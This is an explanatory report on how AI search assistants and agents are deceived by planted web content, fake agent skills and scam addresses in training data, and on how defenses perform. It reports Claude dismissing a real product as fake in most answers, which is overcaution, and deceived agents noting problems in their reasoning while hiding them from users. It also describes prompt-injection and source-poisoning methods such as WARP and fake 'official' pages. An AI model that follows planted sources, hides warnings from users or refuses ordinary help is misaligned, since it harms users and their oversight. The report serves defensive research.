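An agent can also install skills, which are packages of instructions and programs for tasks such as booking flights or trading crypto. Skills often run with the agent's access to files, passwords and wallets, so one bad skill can expose all of them.

Chen and colleagues tested such recommendations in an extension of SearchGEO. They invented 18 skills, covering six tasks on each of three agent platforms (OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and Hermes Agent), including payroll and trading. Three planted sources recommended each skill. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the 18 fakes and GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none. GPT-5.4 mini had been one of the most resistant models in the main test, so resistance to manipulated product recommendations may not carry over to software.

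Claude's caution also made it unhelpful about OpenClaw, a real product. In a separate set of ten questions, with nothing planted in the search results, Claude dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight answers and gave no useful help in any. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten usefully, but when the researchers planted sources, it gave the exact command for installing the fake skill every time.

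Claude seems to have reacted partly to the stakes. The researchers rewrote four of the tasks so that the skill only read information, for example by summarizing flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude no longer dismissed OpenClaw in any of them, though three of the four answers were still unhelpful. It also didn't dismiss any tool in 11 ordinary questions about Hermes Agent and other developer tools, which suggests that the problem was specific to OpenClaw, but both samples are very small.

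Some suspicion of OpenClaw's skills was reasonable. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones (*ClawHavoc*, 2026), of which 111 posed as crypto tools such as Solana wallets and wallet trackers. Most of the 341 included a request to install an extra program that could steal passwords, browser data and crypto wallets. By February 16, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, some posing as security scanners, among more than 10,700.

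Popularity was a poor guide here too. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills appeared above legitimate ones. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish. By February 5, Antiy CERT, another security team, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills, partly through VirusTotal, but Unit 42 (2026) found five malicious ones that were still available between February and May. One posed as a financial adviser and sent users to banks and crypto exchanges through links that could earn its publisher a commission. Another had agents pool Solana coins for the launch of a meme coin, and outside buyers could mistake the pooled money for ordinary demand. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

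Scanning may be hard to improve. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection tools in *MalSkillBench* and judged none adequate. The strongest tool designed for skills caught 98.4% of attacks hidden in program code but did much worse on harmful instructions in plain language. VirusTotal ranked near the top on skills collected from real marketplaces but near the bottom on the full benchmark. The marketplace skills were an easier test for it because 81% came from two accounts and most used the same method.

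### When is suspicion worth the cost?

The answer depends heavily on how common malicious skills are. Koi's later count puts them at about 7.7% of the skills on ClawHub. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a wider survey that confirmed malicious behavior in 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16%. The surveys covered different marketplaces and may have used different standards of proof, so neither rate applies everywhere.

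Suppose an honest skill is worth $5 to a user and a malicious one costs $500 (both invented figures). One agent installs everything. A second rejects every malicious skill but also 80% of honest ones, much as Claude dismissed OpenClaw in eight of ten answers. If a share $p$ of skills is malicious, the average value per skill is

$$\text{trusting agent: } 5(1-p) - 500p \qquad \text{suspicious agent: } 0.2 \times 5(1-p)$$

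| Share of skills that are malicious | Trusting agent | Suspicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | −$33.89 | $0.92 |
| 0.16% | $4.19 | $1.00 |

The suspicious agent does better once more than about 0.8% of skills are malicious. The threshold would be lower for someone whose agent controls a large crypto wallet, because they have more to lose. But the calculation assumes that users accept a refusal. If they switch to a less careful agent after three unhelpful answers, the first agent's suspicion no longer protects them.

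### Code that contains a scammer's address

A coding assistant can cause a loss with one wrong web address. The developer who lost about $2,500 in November 2024 had asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on pump.fun, a Solana trading platform. Pump.fun had no official programming interface for trading, so scammers could offer a fake one. ChatGPT's code used a fake interface called SolanaApis and sent it the wallet's private key. The developer returned to ChatGPT several times to fix errors in the script before running the final version. Within 30 minutes, the attacker had emptied the wallet.

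Netcraft found that the fraudster had promoted SolanaApis through dozens of repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and through tutorials and forum answers. Some of the GitHub accounts had detailed biographies, profile pictures and believable histories of coding work. At least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. Each copy makes it look as if another independent developer uses the fake interface, and a model may later learn from that copy.

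It is unclear whether ChatGPT found the address through a search or learned it in training. Luo and colleagues describe the incident as a failure of ChatGPT Search, while *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) uses it to introduce a study of what models learn from training data. The difference matters for prevention because removing a scam page from a search engine's index doesn't remove the address from a trained model.

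Scam2Prompt tested models without web access. It used language models to turn the content of known scam pages into programming requests, then gave the requests to four models from 2024. About 4.2% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. It then selected 1,377 harmless requests on which all four models had failed and tried them on seven models released in 2025.

DeepSeek Chat v3.1 did worst, producing malicious code for 47.3% of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 12.9%, largely because its filters blocked 40% of the requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% contained a malicious address, close to GPT-5's 24.7%. Leaving out the 342 requests that name a scam site changes the range only slightly, to between 13.8% and 48.8%.

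None of these figures measures how often an ordinary programming request leads to a scam. Even the 4.2% comes from requests based on scam pages, and the 1,377 requests were the hardest of those. GPT-4o, one of the models used to select them, failed on only about half of them when the researchers tested it again.

Because the models had no search tool, the researchers attribute the malicious addresses to scam pages in the training data. Some may instead be domains that the models made up and scammers had registered.

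When GPT-4o could search the web and was told to check the safety of every address, it still failed 29.4% of the time, down from 50.0%. Guardrails, separate programs that screen a model's input or output, did very little. The best of the three the researchers tried caught 8.4% of the malicious programs, and another caught none. General safety filters probably miss this problem because a program with one bad address looks much like any other program.

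The researchers recommend, but did not test, extracting every address from the finished code and checking it against lists of known scams before the user sees the code. This check would score almost perfectly on their own benchmark because they used such lists to decide which addresses were malicious. It would still miss new scam domains. The study led to 62 domains being added to a major blocklist that had missed them.

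### Controls at the moment of payment

Instructions to the model have the clearest test results of any control. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut the deception rate from about 25% to about 1% and lowered the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 percentage points. Telling agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by only one point. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reports that a 1,200-word security guide cut critical failures from 65 to 2 in its own benchmark of AI agents.

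Such instructions are easy enough to use now, but they still rely on the model's judgment. The scam sites in ScamWorld also stayed the same after the researchers added the warning, whereas real scammers might change their sites in response.

Other controls, such as transaction simulation, a list of approved recipients or a spending limit, can work even when the agent believes the scammer, provided the wallet or bank enforces them and the agent can't change the settings. Neither ScamWorld nor Guardio's tests measured the effect of these three. Wu and colleagues recommend checking the important terms of a transaction before the final action, and Guardio calls for hard boundaries on what agents can do.

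With transaction simulation, a wallet shows what a transaction would change before anyone signs it. This could reveal that claiming a "free gift" would empty the wallet. The simulation also has to report new permissions, because an approval may move nothing at first. Simulation would not expose a fake investment platform, because the deposit would go where the user had agreed to send it. The tests of token checkers show that simulation can find many tokens that buyers can't resell, but that is a narrower task than judging any payment an agent might make.

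A list of approved recipients would block first payments to fake shops, but also to honest ones. Somebody has to verify each new address, and if the agent takes the address from a fake website, the scammer will be on the list. The list also wouldn't block purchases of many fraudulent tokens. An owner who had approved a genuine exchange could still have bought VAULT through it.

A spending limit reduces the loss even when nobody has identified the fraud. With an enforced limit of $50 a day, an owner who notices the problem after three days has lost at most $150. A budget written into the request is much weaker. In ScamWorld, stating a budget had no clear effect on whether agents continued after noticing a problem, and some agents treated it as permission to pay unexpected fees. Even an enforced limit may fail if it applies only to the agent's software, because a thief with the private key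 can sign transfers using other software. Giving the agent a separate wallet with a small balance would limit that loss too.

An agent can stop before a payment and ask a person to confirm it, as Comet did in some of Guardio's runs. The person needs to see the recipient, the amount, any new permission and any problem the agent noticed. Agents may not report those problems. In 164 of 220 ScamWorld cases where a deceived agent had noticed a specific problem, it mentioned the problem in its reasoning but in none of its messages, so a user who saw only the messages would have had no warning. The person may not check carefully either. The developer who used SolanaApis worked through several versions of the code and still ran it.

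## Does vetting the source work?

People who have to confirm an assistant's payments could be more confident if the assistant had already checked where its information came from. A provenance check establishes who published a claim, where it appeared, and whether its sources are independent. The simplest checks cover one page at a time, often by comparing its address with a list of known scams.

### Blocklists

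A blocklist is a list of sites that someone has identified as malicious. Browsers check each address against a blocklist and warn the user if it matches, and an assistant could check its search results the same way. The check takes little computation, and blocklist operators try hard to avoid listing honest sites. When a blocklist misses a scam, it is usually because the scam hasn't been added yet.

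*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured this delay using logs from a large financial company that phishers often impersonated. Many of the fake pages loaded images or code from the company's servers, so the logs recorded when people visited them. Over a year, they recorded 4.8 million victims. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organizations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their full effect. About 62% of the visits came before detection.

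At least 7.4% of the visitors later suffered fraud. Few studies measure how often visits to fake pages lead to losses, but this rate may not apply to people who use assistants. It covers only people who had opened a fake page, and many people who receive a bad link in an answer will never click it.

Blocklists respond faster once somebody reports a site. For *PhishTime* (2020), Oest, Safaei and colleagues built 2,862 harmless imitations of PayPal phishing pages and reported them. The blocklists took as little as 55 minutes on average to list simple pages. Common tricks, such as sending visitors through a link shortener, raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a page up to 19% less likely to be listed at all. Some pages that ran more sophisticated JavaScript escaped the blocklists entirely. *PhishLang* (2024) found that Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into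 Chrome, Firefox and Safari, recognized 35% of pages that used one kind of JavaScript evasion, and 73% after the researchers reported the ones it had missed.

Newer measurements include much longer delays. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. The median time to detection was 16.3 days for domains that criminals had registered themselves and 86 days for hacked sites. The study follows domains from registration, so these figures probably include time before the phishing page went up.

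A long delay does less harm if the page keeps attracting visitors for a long time. If visits are spread evenly over the page's life, then

$$\text{share of visits blocked} = \text{share of scams listed} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{delay}}{\text{lifetime}}\right)$$

The table applies this to three cases, using the 16-hour delay above and the 47 days that a typical hacked pharmacy page lasted in Google's results around 2010. The shares of scams listed come from *Unveiling the Risks of NFT Promotion Scams* (2023). NFTs are unique crypto tokens, often linked to a picture. The inputs come from different years and kinds of fraud, so the results only illustrate how the factors interact.

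| Scam | Share listed | Delay | Lifetime | Visits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, spread by email | 80% | 16 hours | 21 hours | 19% |
| Ordinary phishing, found through search | 80% | 16 hours | 47 days | 79% |
| NFT phishing, found through search | 19% | 16 hours | 47 days | 19% |

For an assistant that finds pages through search, the share of scams on a blocklist matters far more than a delay of a few hours in adding them, and by that measure crypto users are poorly protected. In the NFT study, Safe Browsing detected 79.9% of ordinary phishing sites but only 18.8% of NFT phishing sites. Its median detection time was 84 minutes for ordinary sites and almost five hours for NFT sites. After a week, about 74% of the NFT sites still had no detections from any of the security tools the researchers consulted.

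Lists of dangerous crypto addresses have similar gaps. *WalletProbe* (2025) tested browser-extension wallets, and 29 gave no warning when a user sent money to a known phishing address. Ten could recognize some labeled addresses. Seven of those ten caught only 8.56% of them on average, and none that had been flagged in the previous two months.

Using several lists helps because they contain different sites. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free threat lists with the domain names that real users had looked up. Of the names that matched, one pair of lists shared 27, another pair shared three, and the remaining pair shared none. An assistant that relied on only one list would miss most of what the others caught.

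Blocklist operators could also look for related sites instead of waiting for reports. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts with one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. The system found campaigns a median of eight days before Japan's national cybersecurity response team verified them. It also found 77,391 new addresses, 80.5% of which were later flagged by at least one of about 90 security engines. A flag from a single engine is weak evidence, and the other 19.5% could include honest sites and scams that every engine missed.

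### Old and respected domains

Scammers often use new domains, which can cost as little as $1, so an assistant could distrust any site registered in the last few months. This check doesn't require a victim to report the site first, but it would also count against every honest business that has just opened, including the makers of most new tokens.

Many phishing sites would pass a check of the domain's age. In the data collected by Lim and colleagues, 33.9% of the domains belonged to legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, and criminals had registered the other 66.1% for phishing. These figures exclude shared platforms such as Blogspot, where a new scam page can sit on a domain that is decades old. A fraudster can also buy an old domain, as the operators of private blog networks often do. The pages that Guerra and colleagues planted did best on an old website.

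A domain's age can also be hard to find. Public registration records supplied a date for only 62.4% of the phishing domains that Lim and colleagues studied, partly because of European privacy law. Adding archived lists of active domains and other sources raised this to 76.3%.

A respected host can protect a scam from blocklists. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDFs that lure readers into clicking harmful links. Over 17 months, Safe Browsing listed 0.4% of the PDFs' addresses, and almost none of those were on well-known hosts. Blocking a whole university website because of one bad PDF would cut off thousands of good pages, so blocklist operators have a reason to avoid doing so. The scammers who planted fake airline phone numbers on government and university sites could benefit from the same caution.

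Age is more useful for comparing two sites that both claim to be official, because an imitation usually comes later. Luo and colleagues set up a website about an invented subject and, three weeks later, a fake version on another domain. They labelled the fake the "Official Website" and added a warning not to trust the original. Perplexity accepted the fake as authentic with all eight models they tried, and warned users about the real site. With six of the models, it took information only from the fake. Registration dates would have given the assistant a reason to prefer the original, though they would be misleading if a real company had recently moved to a new domain.

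### Scores based on links

A search engine can also judge a site by who links to it. One approach starts with a few sites that people have checked by hand and passes some of their credibility along each link. In a simple version, the score of any other site is

$$T(p) = 0.85 \sum_{q \to p} \frac{T(q)}{L(q)}$$

where the sum covers every site $q$ that links to site $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of sites that $q$ links to. The factor of 0.85 makes credibility fade with distance.

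Suppose a financial regulator has a score of 1 and links to 20 sites, including a newspaper. The newspaper gets 0.85 × 1/20 = 0.0425. If the newspaper links to 50 sites, including a genuine wallet maker, each of those gets 0.85 × 0.0425/50, or about 0.0007. A thousand fake review sites that link only to one another would get zero, however many links they add, which is the main advantage over counting links.

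But a fake wallet would get the same score of 0.0007 as the real one if its maker bought or planted a single link on the newspaper's site. If the system scored whole domains, a page on a hacked university site would get the university's score, which is higher still. Pharmacy pages planted on hacked sites and private blog networks exploited much the same weakness in ordinary search engines.

The score is also zero for an honest token that no trusted source has linked to yet, so a low score is weak evidence of fraud.

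### Lists of official addresses

An assistant's developers can list genuine addresses instead of known scams. If a user asks for a particular wallet, the assistant looks up the company's name and gives the domain on the list. For a token, it gives the listed contract address, because the blockchain record alone doesn't show which address is genuine.

The method works even on the day a fake appears, because nobody has to discover the fake first. Its main drawback is upkeep, since somebody has to verify each entry through a channel that a scammer doesn't control, then update it when a company changes its domain or a project moves to a new contract. An outdated entry can be dangerous, because if a brand closes and lets its domain expire, the list will send users to whoever registers the domain next.

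An official list also can't show whether a listed token is a good investment, and it can't help with a token too new to be on it. A list that adds every applicant would cover more tokens but would include fraudulent ones. A selective list is safer, but the assistant must then explain that an unlisted token is unverified, not necessarily fake.

A model's memory is a poor substitute for a maintained list because models sometimes invent domains, as they did in Netcraft's 2025 test. Memory can still help with famous names. In tests by Luo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often identified the real official site from its own knowledge when a detector misjudged a link, particularly for software downloads and crypto.

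### A second check on the finished answer

Luo and colleagues built their defense to work outside the assistant, so a user could add it to a product whose search system they can't change. It takes the finished answer and its references and passes them to an agent running GPT-4.1. The agent has two tools:

- Content refinement looks for signs of phishing, malware, scams, spam, fake news or illegal content. It keeps the original answer and adds a warning or a safer alternative.
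- A URL detector judges each link in the references. The agent then combines the results and lists the links it considers safe.

The researchers tested three detectors on 204 links, 83 of them malicious. They also ran the full defense on the 46 answers that had cited a malicious link without a warning, and counted each answer that gained a warning as a success.

| Detector | How it judges a link | Malicious links caught, of 83 | Safe links wrongly flagged, of 121 | Answers that gained a warning, of 46 |
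|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 15 features, including the address's length and the domain's age | 83 | 83 | 46 |
| PhishLLM | Whether a page imitates a brand on the wrong domain and asks for login details | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| HtmlLLM | GPT-4.1 reads the address and the page's code | 67 | 13 | 36 |
| No detector | A refinement prompt alone | not applicable | not applicable | 17 |

HtmlLLM gave the best balance. With it, the defense added warnings to 36 of the 46 answers (78.3%) but didn't delete the malicious links. The detector wrongly flagged 13 safe links out of 121, which the paper treats as a loss of about 10.7% of the available information. The researchers consider this loss small because the answer usually has other safe links.

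XGBoost flagged every unsafe link, but it also flagged more than two thirds of the safe ones, so users would soon learn to ignore it. Counting warnings is therefore not enough to judge a detector. The result is also discouraging for domain age as a check, although age was only one of the 15 features.

PhishLLM did poorly partly because about half of the malicious links weren't phishing. A fake software download, for instance, needs no login form. But even if both links it caught were phishing, it caught only two of about 42 phishing links. It identifies a brand's domain without a fixed list, so a well-maintained official list might do better.

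HtmlLLM's false alarms would be a much bigger problem in everyday use, where malicious links are rarer. In the test, 41% of the links were malicious, while Netcraft found that 0.28% were malicious in assistants' answers about login pages. At that rate, among 100,000 links, the detector would catch about 226 of 280 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 10,700 safe ones, or 47 false alarms for every scam caught. If an answer has seven links, as Netcraft's did on average, more than half of all answers would contain a false alarm. The safe links in the test came from answers that also cited malicious sites, so they may have been unusually hard to judge. Luo and colleagues didn't run the defense on ordinary answers, which would have shown how often it raises false alarms there.

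A site can also fool the detector by cloaking, which means showing it a harmless version of a page. The detector's instructions also tell GPT-4.1 not to flag well-known forums and wikis unless the page itself is clearly malicious, so a Reddit comment that praises a fake wallet would probably pass.

Even so, a dedicated tool seems more promising than a general instruction to be careful. Dong and colleagues found that reminding search agents about unreliable sources did not consistently protect them, and general-purpose guardrails caught few of the malicious programs in Scam2Prompt.

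### Leaving out pages that anyone can edit

A developer can also exclude whole categories of sources. Zhang and colleagues tested this defense against WARP, their attack that adds a sentence to a page research agents often read. They blocked Co-STORM from using eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. The block stopped the attack by design, since text planted on those platforms could no longer reach the agent.

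| Average per question | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sources retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM did not search more to replace the missing pages. It simply wrote from fewer sources, and the quality score hardly changed.

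Zhang and colleagues think these figures understate the loss. A language model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and a fluent report can score well on all four even if its sources are poor. The researchers argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model behind Co-STORM writes. The diversity measure compares the meaning of the sources' text, so it may miss the difference between a company's help page and a customer's account of trying to cancel. None of the scores measured whether a user could solve their problem with the report.

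The loss probably varies by topic too. An official page may be enough for someone who wants a wallet's download link, but someone who suspects a new exchange of blocking withdrawals may find the first complaints on Reddit. Blocking Reddit would remove those warnings along with the planted praise. The loss might also be greater for agents that read fewer pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieves only about six per question, and nearly a quarter of them are user-generated.

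Such pages make up 0.4% of the citations by OpenAI's research agent and 12.1% of those by Gemini's, or about 3.5 citations per Gemini report. Gemini cited one YouTube video about canceling an internet service in answers to 19 different questions, which would make the video's description or comments an attractive target.

OpenAI's low figure shows that a research agent can produce reports with almost no citations to these platforms, but the agent may still read them, since the researchers could see only what it cited. They also didn't compare the quality of the two products' reports, so we don't know whether OpenAI's approach makes its reports worse.

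Blocking eight platforms leaves attackers many other places to plant text, including smaller forums and hacked websites. An assistant could keep all its sources and screen the text instead. One common filter rejects text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, because some older attacks used near-gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of this filter on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 without. The planted text was slightly easier to predict than ordinary comments, so the filter would have discarded honest posts and kept the advertisements.

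Asking a language model to judge each snippet would be more flexible. Screening only user-generated pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and screening every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated these increases but did not measure how many planted snippets the model would catch.

### Signed content

Digital signatures let an assistant check a publisher's identity without guessing from the domain. Suppose a wallet company publishes its token's contract address. Its software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs the hash with a secret key. The assistant recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the company's public key. If a hacker has changed one character of the contract address, the check fails.

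C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, uses this method mainly for images, video and audio. It gives a file a signed record that can show which device or program made the file and how it was edited. A certificate connects the signature to a named organization, which may be the maker of the camera or software rather than the person who used it.

A valid signature shows who signed the content and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the content is true. A fraudster can sign a false review with their own key, and Reddit could sign every comment on its site without making any of them more reliable. A video of a staged demonstration of a fake product can carry an accurate signed record that a real camera filmed it.

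Signatures would help most against impersonation, provided the assistant knows which key belongs to the real company. That requires something like an official list of keys, which would be hard to keep complete and current, just as a list of domains is. The assistant also has to know which publishers always sign. Otherwise a scammer can copy a page, remove the signature and change the payment address, and the result will look like any other unsigned page. Rejecting everything unsigned would prevent this, but it would also exclude honest publishers who don't sign their pages.

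Neither Luo and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested signatures as a defense, so their results don't show how many bad answers signing would prevent. A useful experiment would give an assistant genuine signed pages, altered copies, unsigned copies and false pages with valid signatures from unknown publishers. The false pages would be especially important, because an assistant that took every valid signature as a sign of honesty could become easier to deceive.

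## Does comparing sources work?

A valid signature shows who published a page, but the publisher may still be lying. An assistant could instead compare what different pages say and distrust a claim that most of them contradict. This works only if enough honest pages answer the same question.

### A vote among pages

An assistant normally gives the model all the retrieved pages together, so one planted page can affect how the model uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system called RobustRAG, which divides the pages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted page can spoil its own group's answer but not the other groups' answers. One version of the system counts how many answers contain each keyword. The model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords,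 without seeing the pages again.

Because each page has limited influence, the researchers can prove for some questions that the answer will be right whatever a fixed number of planted pages contain. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when not under attack and had a guarantee for 38%, while an ordinary system answered 69% correctly and had no guarantees. An attacker couldn't necessarily exploit the questions without a guarantee. RobustRAG cut the success rate of simulated attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Most of the tests used one planted page among ten.

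Reducing pages to keywords loses a lot of information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead. The model answers from each page separately, and a smaller model tests every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the larger model writes the final answer from those pages. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked pages. Ten pages require ten answers and 45 comparisons before the final answer.

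The difference is clearest in longer answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten pages, an instruction injected into the last page cut an ordinary system's quality score from 81 to 10 out of 100. RobustRAG scored 61 with or without the attack, while ReliabilityRAG scored 80 without it and 79 with it. When a page of false evidence was placed at the top of the results, the ordinary system's accuracy on RealtimeQA fell from 77% to 45%, while ReliabilityRAG's fell from 76% to 70%.

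ReliabilityRAG's guarantee depends on how well the smaller model detects contradictions. If that model never makes a mistake, the system keeps exactly the honest pages as long as fewer than half of all the pages are planted. If the model sometimes errs, the proof holds only for large sets of pages in which at most one fifth are planted. In simulations with ten pages and an imperfect detector, the system rarely kept a planted page until more than about three of the ten were planted.

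A second version of ReliabilityRAG, for larger sets of pages, samples high-ranked pages more often, which helps if planted pages rank low. In a test on RealtimeQA with 50 pages and a small model, the attack succeeded about 1% of the time when the planted page ranked last and about 22% when it ranked first. A spammer who hacks a respected website to get a high ranking could therefore also gain more influence over the vote.

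### Three planted pages, then six

Suppose a user asks for the official website of a well-known wallet, and the assistant retrieves ten pages. Seven give the real address, and three planted pages give a fake one. If the model answers from each page separately and the assistant takes the most common answer, it returns the real address by seven votes to three.

The result depends on the size of the groups. If the model reads the pages in pairs, the three planted pages could corrupt three of the five answers, and the real address would lose its majority.

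If six of the ten pages are planted, the fake address still wins six to four when the model reads each page separately. ReliabilityRAG would keep the six planted pages as the largest consistent set and discard the four genuine ones. An ordinary assistant would at least see both addresses and might warn the user.

For comparing sources to work, honest pages also have to contain the answer. The table adds a case where most honest pages don't contain it, and another about a fraudulent new token. All the numbers are invented.

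| Question | Pages retrieved | True answer | False answer | No answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the wallet's address? | 7 honest, 3 planted | 7 | 3 | 0 | True |
| What is the wallet's address? | 4 honest, 6 planted | 4 | 6 | 0 | False |
| What is the wallet's address? | 7 honest (5 don't give it), 3 planted | 2 | 3 | 5 | False |
| Is this new token safe? | 6 general articles, 4 from the sellers | 0 | 4 | 6 | False |

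The third case may be common. Shen and colleagues found that only 19% to 31% of the Google results for their test questions contained the correct answer word for word. Many of the results were shortened snippets, so the full pages would probably have contained it more often. Xiang and colleagues say that a system can answer robustly only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones.

This assumption fails for a new token on its first day. General articles about crypto don't mention the token, so they can't contradict its sellers. ReliabilityRAG drops pages that don't let the model answer the question, which would leave only the sellers' pages, and these would all agree.

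Recommendations cause a different problem, because honest reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviews prefer wallet A, two prefer B, two prefer C, and three planted reviews prefer a fake wallet. If the smaller model treats different preferences as contradictions, the fake wallet ties for first with only three of the ten reviews. If it doesn't, it finds no contradiction and keeps the planted reviews. The research teams tested factual questions and biographies, not product recommendations, so their results apply better to a request for a wallet's official address than to a question about which wallet is best.

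### Clues in the wording

A detector that judges each page by its wording doesn't need most pages to be honest. Filters for hard-to-predict text failed against WARP because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. Flagging fluent text instead would still do poorly. The best of the three measures Zhang and colleagues tried would pick the planted snippet from a pair of one planted and one ordinary snippet 67.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.675), compared with 50% for guessing.

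A small trained classifier would need less computing power than a language model to screen every page. But Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a labeled collection of planted and ordinary posts to train it on, and that it would always lag behind new methods of manipulation.

Checking the finished report for anything unusual doesn't work well either. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with the one the same agent wrote on the same question before the attack. The pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, while clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The attack changes so little that the report still looks normal, and in real use there would be no clean version to compare it with.

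*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model recognizes manipulation when it does read every text. The researchers used 15 methods to edit product descriptions so that a language model would rank the product higher. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, then judged whether each description contained anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Its threshold was set so that it flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions. The researchers also tried a filter for promotional words and phrases such as "top choice", which flagged the same share of them.

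The last column of the table shows how much of each edit's average gain in rank remained after the researchers restored the original text wherever either filter flagged the edited text.

| Edit to the description | Judge flags | Keyword filter flags | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 76% | 40% | 7% |
| Add statistics | 74% | 19% | 24% |
| Combine several styles | 31% | 74% | 12% |
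| Try many versions on the ranking model | 22% | 43% | 46% |
| Add a summary for AI readers | 18% | 39% | 58% |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 10% | 31% | 52% |

Using both filters helps because they catch different edits, but together they flag 10% of unedited descriptions. The false-alarm rate can also vary between collections. A threshold that flagged 5% of unedited descriptions in four of the collections flagged 43% in the fifth.

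Fraudsters could probably do better than these edits, because none of the 15 methods was designed to avoid the judge. The results also don't show how well the judge detects fraud, because an honest wallet maker may add statistics and write confidently, and a scammer may write plainly.

### Honest promotion and false claims

*Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) separates optimization from deception. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one of five source pages in two ways. The honest version had clearer structure and more authoritative wording but kept the facts. The dishonest version used the same techniques but also repeated a false claim at least three times and supported it with fabricated evidence, such as invented experts and studies. A useful defense should remove the false claim without penalizing the honest version.

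With no defense, the attack succeeded 55.7% of the time on average across three open models. An answer that hedged or gave both the true and false claims counted as half a success. Two general safety filters, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, lowered the rate only to 54.0% and 52.5%. They screen for harmful content, and the attack's pages read like ordinary informative articles.

A third tool, NeMo Self-Check, has the model check whether the retrieved pages support its answer. A false answer can be expected to pass this check if a planted page supports it. On one model, the tool blocked 12 answers based on clean pages and only 8 based on pages with the false claim. On another, it blocked 98.4% of answers based on clean pages, so it appeared to stop the attack only because it blocked nearly every answer.

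A poor filter can help the attacker. With Granite Guardian as the filter, one model's answers became worse on 74 questions and better on 57. Zheng and colleagues explain that the filter can remove genuine passages that contradict the false claim, which leaves the model with less evidence against it.

The researchers then trained a small detector, C-GEO Guard, on examples of honest and dishonest rewriting. It compares each passage with typical examples of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake endorsements and invented studies. It cut the attacks' average success rate to 29.2% and hardly changed accuracy on questions without an attack.

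C-GEO Guard wrongly removed 2.3% of clean passages. The test used about 11 passages per question, so if the errors were independent, roughly a quarter of ordinary answers would lose at least one clean passage. Losing a passage may matter more for a new token, where one skeptical article could be the only warning.

The detector also worked when another model, GPT-5.5, wrote the pages from the same instructions, reducing the attack's success rate from 55.7% to 22.1%. The drop was smaller, from 50.6% to 34.4%, with independently written instructions that didn't require repeating the false claim. The detector may therefore have partly learned to recognize the style of the original instructions. No attacker tried to evade it, and the tests used only one planted page per question.

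In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction, but they define an attack differently. Their attack pages keep the original facts and change only the presentation. An attack succeeds if the answer uses the rewritten page as a supporting source, even if the answer is correct.

Their defense, GEO Defender, combines a reranker with written guidelines for the answering model. The reranker is trained to place a rewritten page below its original and below another relevant page. A second model produces the guidelines by comparing cases where the defense worked with cases where it failed, then revising them. The researchers used 36 examples to build the defense and 616 to test it, each with one rewritten page among ten.

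GEO Defender cut the average success rate on five recent models from 50.3% to 6.2%, and it also worked on four unseen rewriting methods. On GPT-5.5, each of its two parts alone cut the rate from 45.5% to about 10%, and together they cut it to 5.0%. Answer quality barely changed.

These results show that a search company can counteract optimization, but doing so would also demote honest businesses that rewrite their pages. A fraudster who competes with those businesses might benefit if the fraudster's own page is plainly written. To protect users from fake wallets, a developer needs to distinguish promotion from false claims, as Counter-GEO-Bench does. In that benchmark's main test, C-GEO Guard reduced the attack's success rate by only about half compared with no defense.

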